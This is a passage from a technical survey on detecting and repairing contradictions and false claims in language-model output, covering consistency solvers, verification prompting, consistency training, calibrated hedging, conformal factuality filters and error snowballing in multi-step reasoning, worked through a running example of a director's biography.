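In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung, Welleck and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then to explain those explanations. A branch ended when GPT-3 affirmed a statement and denied its negation, or the reverse. A solver then chose truth values for the whole tree of explanations. For example, the explanation that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek counts against the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars".

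ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues, has a model generate several answers to each question and uses an entailment classifier to find conflicts between them. In their example, the model's top answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. Because these answers conflict, a solver changes the one for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second-ranked answer.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD achieved an F1 of 91.4 with detected relations and 86.2 with rules that people had selected, though the selected rules gave slightly higher consistency. Rules like "a dog has a tail" have exceptions, so following them strictly can increase consistency but reduce accuracy.

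*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a method that has the model generate reasons for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. REFLEX then asks the model separately whether each reason is true and whether it supports the answer. The resulting graphs of statements average over 350 statements per question. Across three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points but changed accuracy by no more than one point.

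These four systems answer short questions, for which a developer can easily list the candidate answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains why related methods are hard to extend to long answers. One draft may split a claim that another combines with something else, which makes claims hard to match across drafts. The probability a model gives to a passage also depends on the passage's length and wording, so it is a poor way to weight the passage's claims.

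### Later solvers and probabilities

More recent systems apply the same idea to longer outputs. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) combines several diagrams that a model drew from one description. It estimates each element's probability from these diagrams, then finds the most probable combination of elements that meets all the constraints. A majority vote on each element would ignore those constraints.

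*FactReasoner* (2025) splits a long answer into claims and retrieves evidence for them. It then calculates how probable each claim is, given which claims and pieces of evidence support or contradict one another. *FactCorrector* (2026) corrects long answers, and also uses a graph with approximate probability calculations.

A probability for each claim is more useful for a threshold than a solver's list of true and false labels. Under the independence assumption used above, taking the contradiction into account changes the biography's confidences to 0.84 for the birth year, 0.68 for the appointment and 0.37 for the age. At a threshold of 0.75, only the birth year passes. (The least-squares repair gave different values because it spread the correction evenly.)

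Contradictions among three or more claims are not necessarily difficult for a solver. Once a program has found the three conflicting claims in the biography, it can add a single constraint that at least one of them is false. Finding such constraints is harder. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) sketches a general method that would rate the consistency of pairs of claims, then groups of three and so on, but concludes that the method isn't yet suitable for practical solvers.

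### Containing a contradiction instead of removing it

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) propose keeping contradictions and limiting their effects. Their system is a *Belnap computer*, named after the logician Nuel Belnap, who described in 1977 how a machine could reason with incomplete or inconsistent information.

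The system asks a language model separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. The system records a contradiction if the model does both, and a gap in the model's knowledge if it does neither. One model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts earlier discoveries.

The system then reasons in a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. Kyburg restricted the number of premises in an inference for a similar purpose. Allen and colleagues tried their system on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, and it inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and could continue reasoning about everything else.

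On two sets of factual questions, asking both questions instead of one raised macro-F1, the average of F1 scores across categories, by about 6 percentage points. But the system answered fewer questions, because it abstains when the two answers conflict or neither is definite.

This approach suits a database whose maintainers can investigate the conflicts. It is harder to apply to a biography, because someone still has to decide what to print about the director's age. The two questions, like the negation check, would miss the biography's contradiction unless the system had a rule for calculating her age from the two dates.

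### Checking while the model writes

A program can also check each new claim against a record of the earlier ones. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models a set of facts and rules, followed by about five related questions. After answering each question, the model translated its answer into a logical formula, and a solver checked whether the formula was consistent with the facts and the previous answers.

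If a new answer is inconsistent with earlier ones, the solver identifies the conflicting answers and the model tries to repair them. It can change the new answer, for example to "unknown", or keep it but drop some of what it implies. If neither works, the model can withdraw earlier answers.

| Method, with DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | Sets of answers without a contradiction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
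| Each question separately | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| 20 attempts per question, then a vote | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting makes individual answers more accurate but does little for consistency, because each vote concerns only one question. With the solver, the high consistency scores are partly expected, since the same kind of check produces the answers and grades them. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the repairs help. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 80% and 68%, and the sample sizes in its test of the translation step don't add up.

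The repair gives priority to keeping earlier answers, so the order of the questions matters, as it did with a sequential threshold. Allowing the model to withdraw earlier answers raised the average share of consistent sets only from 89% to 91%.

Showing the model its earlier answers is simpler than using a solver but carries a similar risk. BeliefBank added relevant earlier answers to later prompts for the model Macaw. When the prompt said that a swallow is not a fish, Macaw correctly answered that a swallow has no gills. But when the prompt included the false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer said that a poodle is a dog.

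*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) describes a method meant to keep errors from spreading. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In the most effective version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy a mistake from it. On biographies, this raised the share of supported claims from about 56% to 71%. Some of that improvement came from leaving claims out, since the number per biography fell from about 17 to 12.

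Chain-of-verification doesn't necessarily resolve a contradiction. If a draft says that someone born in 1920 did something in 1950 at age 35, the model may answer "1920", "1950" and "35" to separate questions, and each answer would confirm the draft. Adding "How old was someone born in 1920 in the year 1950?" would reveal the problem, but the model has to generate that question.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen et al., 2023) describes a method that shows a model several of its own drafts and asks it to select the one that agrees most with the others. This extends voting to texts that have no single final answer to count. However, the model must choose an existing draft, so it can't combine a correct date from one with a correct age from another.

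*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines the drafts while writing a new one. It runs several copies of the model in parallel, each with a different draft in its prompt, and adds up their log-probabilities for the next token. If most drafts give 1920 as the birth year, the new draft will usually give 1920 too, even if one draft gives 1914. The researchers report a 15.4% improvement in factual accuracy on biographies. The method doesn't check for contradictions, so the new draft can still combine dates and an age that each appear in most drafts but contradict each other.

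### Training for logical consistency

A developer may prefer a model that needs fewer repairs. Older models could contradict themselves even on simple questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari train models on logical rules, first in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) and then in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. They use a *semantic loss*, a penalty that grows as the model's confidences make a rule less likely to hold. For the biography, the rule is that the three claims aren't all true. Treating the confidences as independent, the loss is

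$$-\ln(1-p_1p_2p_3)=-\ln(1-0.95\times0.90\times0.80)=-\ln 0.316\approx1.15.$$

Training lowers the confidences until the rule is likely to hold. If each claim had its own adjustable log-odds, the first training step would lower them in proportion to 1 − p, so the log-odds for the age would fall four times as much as those for the birth year. Like weighted satisfiability, training mostly changes the claim with the lowest confidence.

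A model could also reduce the loss to almost nothing by denying all three claims, so the training has to include known facts as well as rules. Calanzone and colleagues found that their training improved consistency even with few facts, and that some of the improvement carried over to related facts the model hadn't seen in training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a separate method, REPAIR, which tests whether a model's preferences are consistent. For instance, a model that ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. REPAIR combines noisy comparisons into a single ranking and trains the model on comparisons that agree with it.

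*Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (2025) addresses a different kind of consistency. It adjusts individual components of a model so that the model gives similar responses to prompts with the same meaning. This could make the three claims in the biography more stable across prompts, but they might still contradict each other.

Training a model to be consistent adds no checking when the model is in use, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be consistent. A developer who needs that guarantee still has to check the finished text.

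### Deleting, revising or weakening a claim

Once a program has found a contradiction, it can delete a claim, replace it with another or make it less specific. The table compares these repairs for the biography, again assuming that the claims would be independent if they didn't contradict one another.

| Repair | Resulting text | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the age | "Born in 1920, she became director in 1950." | 0.54 |
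| Revise the age | "Born in 1920, she became director in 1950, aged 29 or 30." | 0.54 |
| Delete the age and appointment | "She was born in 1920." | 0.84 |
| Weaken all three | "Born between 1914 and 1920, she became director between 1950 and 1956, aged between 29 and 35." | At least 0.89 |

Revising the age adds no risk because the new age follows from the dates. If either date is wrong, though, the revised text contains two errors instead of one. The weakened version is true as long as two of the three original claims are true. It is the only version that keeps all three topics and passes a threshold of 0.75, but it gives a seven-year range instead of a date.

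A model can also keep the exact claim and state how uncertain it is. Band and colleagues (2024) train models to do this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a text linguistically calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes a two-stage method for training Llama 2 7B to state its confidence in what it writes. In the first stage, the model wrote several answers to each request and was then trained on summaries of them. The summaries included phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", with the confidence based on how often the answers agreed. In the second stage, a simulated reader used the model's text to assign probabilities to answers to related questions. The model earned a higher reward when the reader gave more probability to the correct answer, so both unjustified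 certainty and needless doubt reduced its reward. The trained model's texts were better calibrated than those of models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. Calibration also improved on biographies, which were not part of the training.

A hedged claim such as "She was probably 35" can be reasonable even if she was 30. But hedged claims can still conflict. Suppose a model writes, "There is a 95% chance that she was born in 1920, a 90% chance that she was appointed in 1950 and an 80% chance that she was 35 when she was appointed." At most two of these claims can be true, so their probabilities should sum to at most 2, but they sum to 2.65. Putting "probably" before each claim avoids the conflict if the word means only "more likely than not", but "almost certainly" is too strong to use for all three.

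The reward that Band and colleagues use doesn't require the model's probabilities to agree with one another. It discourages incoherent probabilities only indirectly, because they make the reader's predictions less accurate. A developer who wants coherent hedges should adjust the confidences to agree before writing the sentences.

### When the errors agree

All of these methods can produce a consistent answer that is false. Suppose a model correctly claims, with confidence 0.95, that the director was born in 1920. It also confuses her with a woman born in 1914, and so claims that she turned 21 in 1935, 30 in 1944 and 40 in 1954, each with confidence 0.80. Rejecting the true birth year gives up a weight of 2.94, while rejecting the three false claims gives up 3 × 1.39 = 4.16, so the solver rejects the true claim.

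The error comes from treating the three false claims as independent evidence, although they all result from one confusion. Counting them once would give them a combined weight of 1.39, and the solver would keep the correct birth year. A developer usually can't tell which claims come from the same mistake, so one mistake that produces several false claims can outweigh a single correct fact.

REFLEX made a similar mistake on a real question. The model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are water reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It correctly labeled as false the claim that deltas are reservoirs that can always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that label to true to agree with the other two answers. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, Kassner and colleagues attributed about 30% of the errors to false beliefs that the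 solver failed to correct.

Intervening during writing doesn't prevent a model from being consistently wrong, because several drafts or answers to checking questions may repeat the same confusion. Training on logical rules has the same weakness if the model's false beliefs satisfy the rules.

Facts from outside the model can help a great deal. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports on models that compared the positions of US states along two axes. The comparisons didn't all fit into a single order. The researchers repaired them, but the repaired order matched reality only after they supplied some correct comparisons. For GPT-4o, they needed 14 on one axis and 22 on the other, out of 1,275 possible pairs. In a small test of BeliefBank, having a person correct an average of six false beliefs early on raised the final F1 and consistency by two percentage points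 each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### When later sentences need the claim

Removing a claim can also damage the text around it. If a program deletes "She became director in 1950", a later sentence that begins "Five years after her appointment" no longer gives the reader a date. Solvers such as those in BeliefBank and REFLEX choose truth values but don't rewrite prose, so a developer has to add that step.

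A developer can tell the solver which claims depend on others, but this may change which claim it rejects. Suppose the biography also says, with confidence 0.75, "At 35, she was the youngest director in the institute's history." If the age is false, that sentence must go too, so rejecting the age now means giving up a total weight of 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49. Rejecting the appointment year gives up only 2.20, so the solver rejects the year instead. Repeating the age makes it harder to remove, even though the new sentence may add no evidence for it.

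*ConWriter* (2026), a system for writing long stories, treats the surrounding text as part of the repair. When a scene breaks a constraint, the program gives the model the evidence of the conflict, a list of content to preserve and a list of forbidden changes. The model then rewrites selected sentences, and the program checks the scene again until it passes or runs out of attempts. The design aims to minimize

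$$\text{distance from the draft}+\mu\times\text{remaining violations}+\nu\times\text{remaining uncertainty},$$

where μ and ν determine how much the last two terms matter. In practice, the program only approximates this minimum. A very small μ would leave contradictions in place to avoid rewriting, while a large one would permit more extensive changes.

Checking a claim before the model continues is safer than checking it afterwards, because no later sentence depends on it. This advantage disappears if the program withdraws an earlier claim. Salla and colleagues could withdraw answers easily because each one stood alone, but in a biography the program would have to revise every sentence written since. Training avoids this problem because it removes nothing from a finished text. Weakening a claim usually does less damage than deleting it, since "in about 1950" still gives "five years later"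 a starting point.

### Which methods use a threshold

Most of these methods use confidence to choose between conflicting claims, but don't require a claim to reach a minimum confidence.

| Method | Use of confidence | Threshold for claims |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, REFLEX | Weights for the solver | None |
| Maieutic prompting | Weights, and a test of each explanation and its negation | None set by the user |
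| ConCoRD | Weights for the solver | None, but it discards detected relations below a cut-off |
| *FactReasoner* | Calculates a probability for each claim | A developer can add one |
| Belnap computer | No numerical confidence | None |
| Salla and colleagues | Ignored | None |
| Chain-of-verification, universal self-consistency | No numerical confidence | None |
| Integrative decoding | Combines probabilities for the next token | None |
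| *ConWriter* | Gives priority to uncertain sentences during repair | None for asserting a claim |
| Semantic loss | Adjusts confidences during training | None |
| Linguistic calibration | States confidence in the text | Readers can apply their own |

A developer can build a threshold into a solver by using each claim's expected score as its weight. At t = 0.75, the biography's claims have expected scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and the consistent set with the highest total contains the birth year and the appointment. The solver leaves out any claim below the threshold because its expected score is negative.

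But these scores use confidences that haven't been adjusted for the contradiction. With the adjusted confidences of 0.84, 0.68 and 0.37, the expected scores are about 0.37, −0.27 and −1.53, so the solver keeps only the birth year. A developer should therefore adjust the confidences for known contradictions before applying the threshold. Otherwise, the appointment date passes with a confidence that is too high.

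## Filtering an answer with a guarantee on the whole

*Conformal filtering* limits how often the final text is wrong, whereas the repairs described so far only choose between conflicting claims. It removes claims that score below a cut-off, which a developer sets using labelled examples. Under certain assumptions, a chosen share of the filtered answers, say 90%, will contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for limiting the error rate of any predictive model.

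### Setting the cut-off

The developer collects questions like those the model will be asked and has the model answer them. A program splits each answer into claims and scores them, and people check which are true. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, this is the highest score among the false claims.

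Suppose the director's biography is one of the labelled answers, with the same confidence scores as before: 0.95 for the birth year, 0.90 for the appointment and 0.80 for the age. If only the age is false, the cut-off is 0.80, which keeps both dates. If only the birth year is false, the cut-off is 0.95, which removes all three claims even though two are true. An answer with no false claims is safe at any cut-off, so it ranks below all the others.

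The developer sorts these cut-offs and chooses one to use on all new answers. With n labelled answers and a permitted error rate of α, it is the kth smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th smallest cut-off. Suppose this is 0.84. It would have removed every false claim from 90 of the labelled answers and missed at least one in each of the other nine (assuming no ties). The filter now applies 0.84 to new answers, and nobody has to check their claims.

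The scores don't have to be calibrated or coherent. Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, although the filter would have to delete many true claims to catch the false ones. A cut-off of 0.84 is just the point on the scoring scale that worked for 90 of the 99 answers, and doesn't mean that each retained claim has at least an 84% chance of being true.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones. More precisely, it should be as if someone had picked the new answer at random from all 100.

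The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the answers are exchangeable, this cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is one of the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. In that case, the new answer's cut-off is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 labelled cut-offs, and the filter removes every false claim from the new answer.

This argument does not require the claims within an answer to be independent. If one confusion produces five false claims, they count as one bad answer.

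With too few labelled answers, the filter has to delete everything, because k is larger than n when n is less than 1/α − 1. A permitted error rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 labelled answers, and 1% requires at least 99.

The 90% is also an average over the labelled sets the developer might have drawn. A developer who happens to draw unusually easy questions will set the cut-off too low and get too many errors for as long as they use it. With 99 labelled answers, the long-run success rate varies from one labelled set to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto set each cut-off on only 25 answers and found a standard deviation of about nine points, though some of that presumably came from their equally small test sets.

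### From true claims to consistent ones

As we saw earlier, true claims are always consistent. An answer that contradicts itself must therefore contain at least one false claim, so

$$P(\text{contradiction})\;\le\;P(\text{at least one false claim})\;\le\;\alpha.$$

A filter that leaves false claims in at most 10% of answers also leaves contradictions in at most 10%, without testing for them. This limit covers contradictions among three or more claims, which a pairwise detector would miss. The actual rate is probably much lower, since many false claims don't conflict with anything else in the answer.

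Like a whole-answer threshold, this guarantee covers whether everything in an answer is true, but it applies to answers in general, not to any particular one. At a cut-off of 0.84, the age is removed from the director's biography, which makes it consistent. At 0.75, the biography would keep all three claims and contradict itself, and would count as one of the failures the guarantee permits.

A developer may therefore still want to test the filtered text for contradictions. Deleting more claims can't break the guarantee, because any subset of true claims is also true. Replacing a claim could break it, and so could the step that turns the remaining claims back into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for that step, and their guarantee assumes that it neither adds nor removes any claims.

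The 20-ticket lottery shows how strict the requirement is. All the claims have the same score and one is always false, so the filter has to delete them all. If it breaks ties with small random changes to the scores, it can keep about two claims on average at a 10% error rate.

Some methods instead limit the average *share* of claims that are false, which doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose every biography contains ten claims, three of which can't all be true, and only one of the ten is false. The biographies meet a 10% limit, yet every one contradicts itself. The 20 lottery claims would meet a 5% limit.

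Such a limit gives some protection if answers are short. If every answer has at most m claims, one false claim makes up at least 1/m of its answer. So if the average share of false claims is at most α, at most a fraction mα of answers contain a false claim. With α at 1%, that is up to 10% of answers if each has ten claims, and up to 50% if each has fifty.

*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction to errors that vary in degree. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard version requires that a stricter setting never increases the error. The share of false claims doesn't meet this requirement. If one of an answer's four claims is false, deleting a true claim raises the share from 25% to 33%. Prinster and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't need this requirement and apply it to medical answers.

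*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) addresses the same problem in models that describe images. It uses a statistical bound that holds for all candidate cut-offs at once. With 400 labelled examples, it can guarantee with 90% confidence that the average share of false claims is at most 17%. This limit is useful, but every description could still contain a contradiction.

### How much of the answer survives

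Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels. The scoring method they favoured counts how many of five fresh answers support a claim.

Before filtering, only 25% or 30% of the biographies were free of false claims (the paper gives both figures). Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of all claims. For the search questions, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only 10% of the claims.

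In one example, GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy gives a birth date and three award nominations. The filtered version omits these but keeps the descriptions of his newspaper work, books and teaching. For a Colombian high jumper, the filter deletes everything, and the reply just recommends a search engine.

Deleting claims one at a time works better for biographies than for reasoning, where a statement needs support from the ones before it, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a way to steer the model towards high-scoring text instead of deleting claims afterwards. Its filtered answers are reportedly more useful than those from ordinary filtering, especially when claims depend heavily on one another.

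Better scores also let the filter keep more of an answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions with a 90% guarantee. Scoring claims by how often they recurred let them keep 24% of the claims on average. Combining four scores, with weights chosen to keep the most claims, raised this to 39%.

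They also let the guarantee vary from answer to answer. Their program estimates the guarantee level that would keep at least 70% of an answer's claims and reports that level to the user. In their example, a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were correct.

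A lower level also weakens the protection against contradictions. At 63%, up to 37% of such answers could contradict themselves. In their main results, Cherian and colleagues allow up to three false claims per biography, because their scores detected errors less reliably in that kind of text. The director's biography could keep all three of its contradictory claims and still meet that standard.

Their theory suggests a way to keep more text and still guarantee consistency. It covers any measure of error that is zero for an empty answer and doesn't increase when claims are deleted. The presence of a contradiction is such a measure, since deleting a claim never creates one. A developer could label the calibration answers for contradictions alone and guarantee that 90% of filtered answers are consistent. The filter would usually delete less, but it would let through answers that are consistent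 and false, such as a biography of the wrong person.

### Guarantees for particular kinds of question

A 90% guarantee is an average over questions, so a filter can meet it and still do poorly on some kinds of question. Suppose 80% of requests are for biographies of famous people and 20% are for biographies of obscure people. After filtering, 95% of the biographies in the first group are free of false claims, compared with 70% in the second. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the filter meets its target even though 30% of the biographies of obscure people, such as the director of a small institute, still contain a false claim.

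Cherian and colleagues studied biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, grouped by how often each person's page was viewed. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied with popularity. Making the cut-off depend on features of the request brought the error rate close to the target in every group. The filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated data with ten levels of difficulty. With a single cut-off, the error rate was above the 10% target on hard prompts and below it on easy ones. With a cut-off that varied with difficulty, it stayed close to the target at every level. The paper's guarantee is different, though, because it only ensures that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct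 answer. The others may be false and may contradict it.

Ye and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual prompt without further assumptions. Guarantees for groups are possible, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves one for filtering false claims. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) points out that the developer also has to know which group each example belongs to. More groups also require more labels. With a separate cut-off for each of eight topics and 99 labelled answers per topic, people would have to check 792 answers.

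### Guarantees that empty answers can meet

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter that deleted everything would meet any target. A filter that empties 90% of answers can meet a 95% target even if half of the remaining answers contain a false claim, because the share of answers without a false claim is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95.

More generally, if the filter leaves some text in a fraction r of answers, the guarantee ensures only that the error rate among those answers is at most α/r. The same limit applies to the rate of contradictions.

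In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested systems that search Wikipedia up to three times and use each set of results to write the next query. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had support for every claim, depending on the model and the questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 96% and 97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

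A follow-up study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), lets the model decide whether to search again. The table shows results from both studies at the 95% target.

| System and questions | Answers with any text left | Claims retained | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fixed procedure: HotpotQA | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fixed procedure: Natural Questions | 10% | 4% | 72% |
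| GPT-4o-mini, fixed procedure: TriviaQA | 48% | 31% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, model decides: HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, model decides: Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, model decides: TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers met the 95% target overall. But nine in ten were empty, and 28% of the rest contained an unsupported claim. GPT-6 Luna did better, but this could be due to either the newer model or the different search procedure.

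Part of the loss comes from the small number of labelled answers. Rehman and Yeh set each filter's cut-off using 30 answers, and for a 95% target the formula gives k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30. The filter then uses the highest of the 30 answers' individual cut-offs, so a single unsupported claim with an unusually high score can remove most of the text from other answers. At a 90% target, k is 28, so the filter uses the third-highest cut-off. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, with the fixed search procedure, lowering the target from 95% to 90% raised retention from 8% to 32%.

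Reports of the error rate should therefore always include the share of answers with text left after filtering and the error rate among those answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose both measures. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. It may not, because a filter could keep a true remark about the shingles vaccine and delete the number of doses, and filtering can't add information that the original answer lacked.

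### What counts as true, and for how long

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose 90% of filtered answers contain only claims that would pass the annotators' check, but 5% of these passing answers contain a false claim that the annotators would miss. Then only 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, of all filtered answers are free of false claims.

Many studies now use language models as annotators. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the same model wrote the answers and judged the claims, so it could have labeled its own errors as true. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had a person check 372 of GPT-5.4's labels, and the person agreed with 86% of them. Not every disagreement means that a false claim was labeled true, but disagreements are frequent enough to matter for a 95% target.

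The link to consistency also depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims as well as factual ones, so an answer could call someone both the finest and the most overrated architect of her generation and still pass. Other studies, such as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), check whether a reference text supports each claim. Claims that all follow from one consistent reference are consistent, but if two web pages give different birth years, each page supports a different claim. Testing the labelled answers for contradictions would reveal some of these problems, because contradictory claims can't all be true.

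Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee did not hold up when new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the reference material included distracting text. Changing the model or the scoring method after calibration can also undermine the guarantee, because the cut-offs were based on the scores that false claims received before the change.

In the example of famous and obscure people, if users begin to ask only about obscure people, the share of biographies without a false claim falls from 90% to 70% and the limit on contradictions rises from 10% to 30%, even though the model and filter are unchanged. A separate 90% guarantee for each group would still hold, since it doesn't depend on how many requests come from each. It would no longer hold if the requests within a group changed, for instance if the labelled biographies of obscure people were all of athletes and users began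 to ask about the directors of small institutes.

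## Keeping multi-step reasoning consistent

Claim-by-claim filtering works less well for reasoning than for lists of facts, because each step in a calculation or proof depends on earlier ones. A false step can invalidate everything after it, and deleting a true step can leave the next one without a premise it needs.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and each has a 0.98 probability of being right if all the earlier steps are right. The probability that all 20 are right is

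$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

As with the sequential threshold, the steps don't have to be independent. For the whole solution to be right with probability 0.9, each of the 20 steps would need to be right with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995.

It is easy to confuse the probability that a step is true, the probability that it is true given its premises, and the probability that the whole chain is *sound*, meaning that every step is true and follows from what came before. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) gives the example of a model solving x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic mistake that gives 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. This last step follows from the one before, so its probability given its premises is 1. But it is false, since the correct answer is 14, and the chain is unsound.

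An unsound chain can still end in the right answer. Suppose unsound versions of the 20-step solution reach the right answer half the time, as they might on a yes/no question. The final answer is then right with probability 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.83. The relevant probability is 0.83 for a user who needs only the answer and 0.67 for one who will reuse the working. The 0.98 for the last step is too high for either purpose.

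The risk of a wrong conclusion depends on how many steps it rests on, not on the length of the text. If an answer needs only 8 steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct if its premises are, the probability that all 8 are correct is about 0.85.

### How one error leads to others

The 0.98 in the example applies only while the earlier steps are right. After a mistake, a model may make further false claims that it would otherwise have avoided. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

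Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Overall, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. (All the claims in this check were false, so a tendency to answer "no" would also have produced high figures.)

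Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced error rates to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained snowballed claims in about 95% of cases. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it counted three flights out of a city that had only two, then planned a route using the third.

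Zhang and colleagues suggest that models follow an error with more false statements because training teaches them to continue a text consistently. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a similar account, in which a false premise strengthens a learned association with further false output. A false step that is consistent with an earlier error therefore has a high probability given its premises, so a sequential threshold will pass it.

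These experiments used models from 2023, and the newer evidence concerns long factual answers, not reasoning. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.08. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the rates were lower, at 29% and about 50%, but the ratio was higher, at 1.71.

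The larger model makes fewer errors, but each one is a stronger sign that another will follow. Part of the difference between the multipliers is arithmetic, since a rate of 74% can't rise by a factor of more than 1.35. But the gap in percentage points also grows, from about 6 to 21. The figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti controls for difficult topics by using only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't control for difficult passages within an answer.

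Later errors were also harder to detect. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies when a model generates a passage several times, so a high value suggests that a claim may be unsupported. It was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. Confidence scores based on agreement between samples may therefore be too high for claims that result from an earlier error.

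### Coherent factuality

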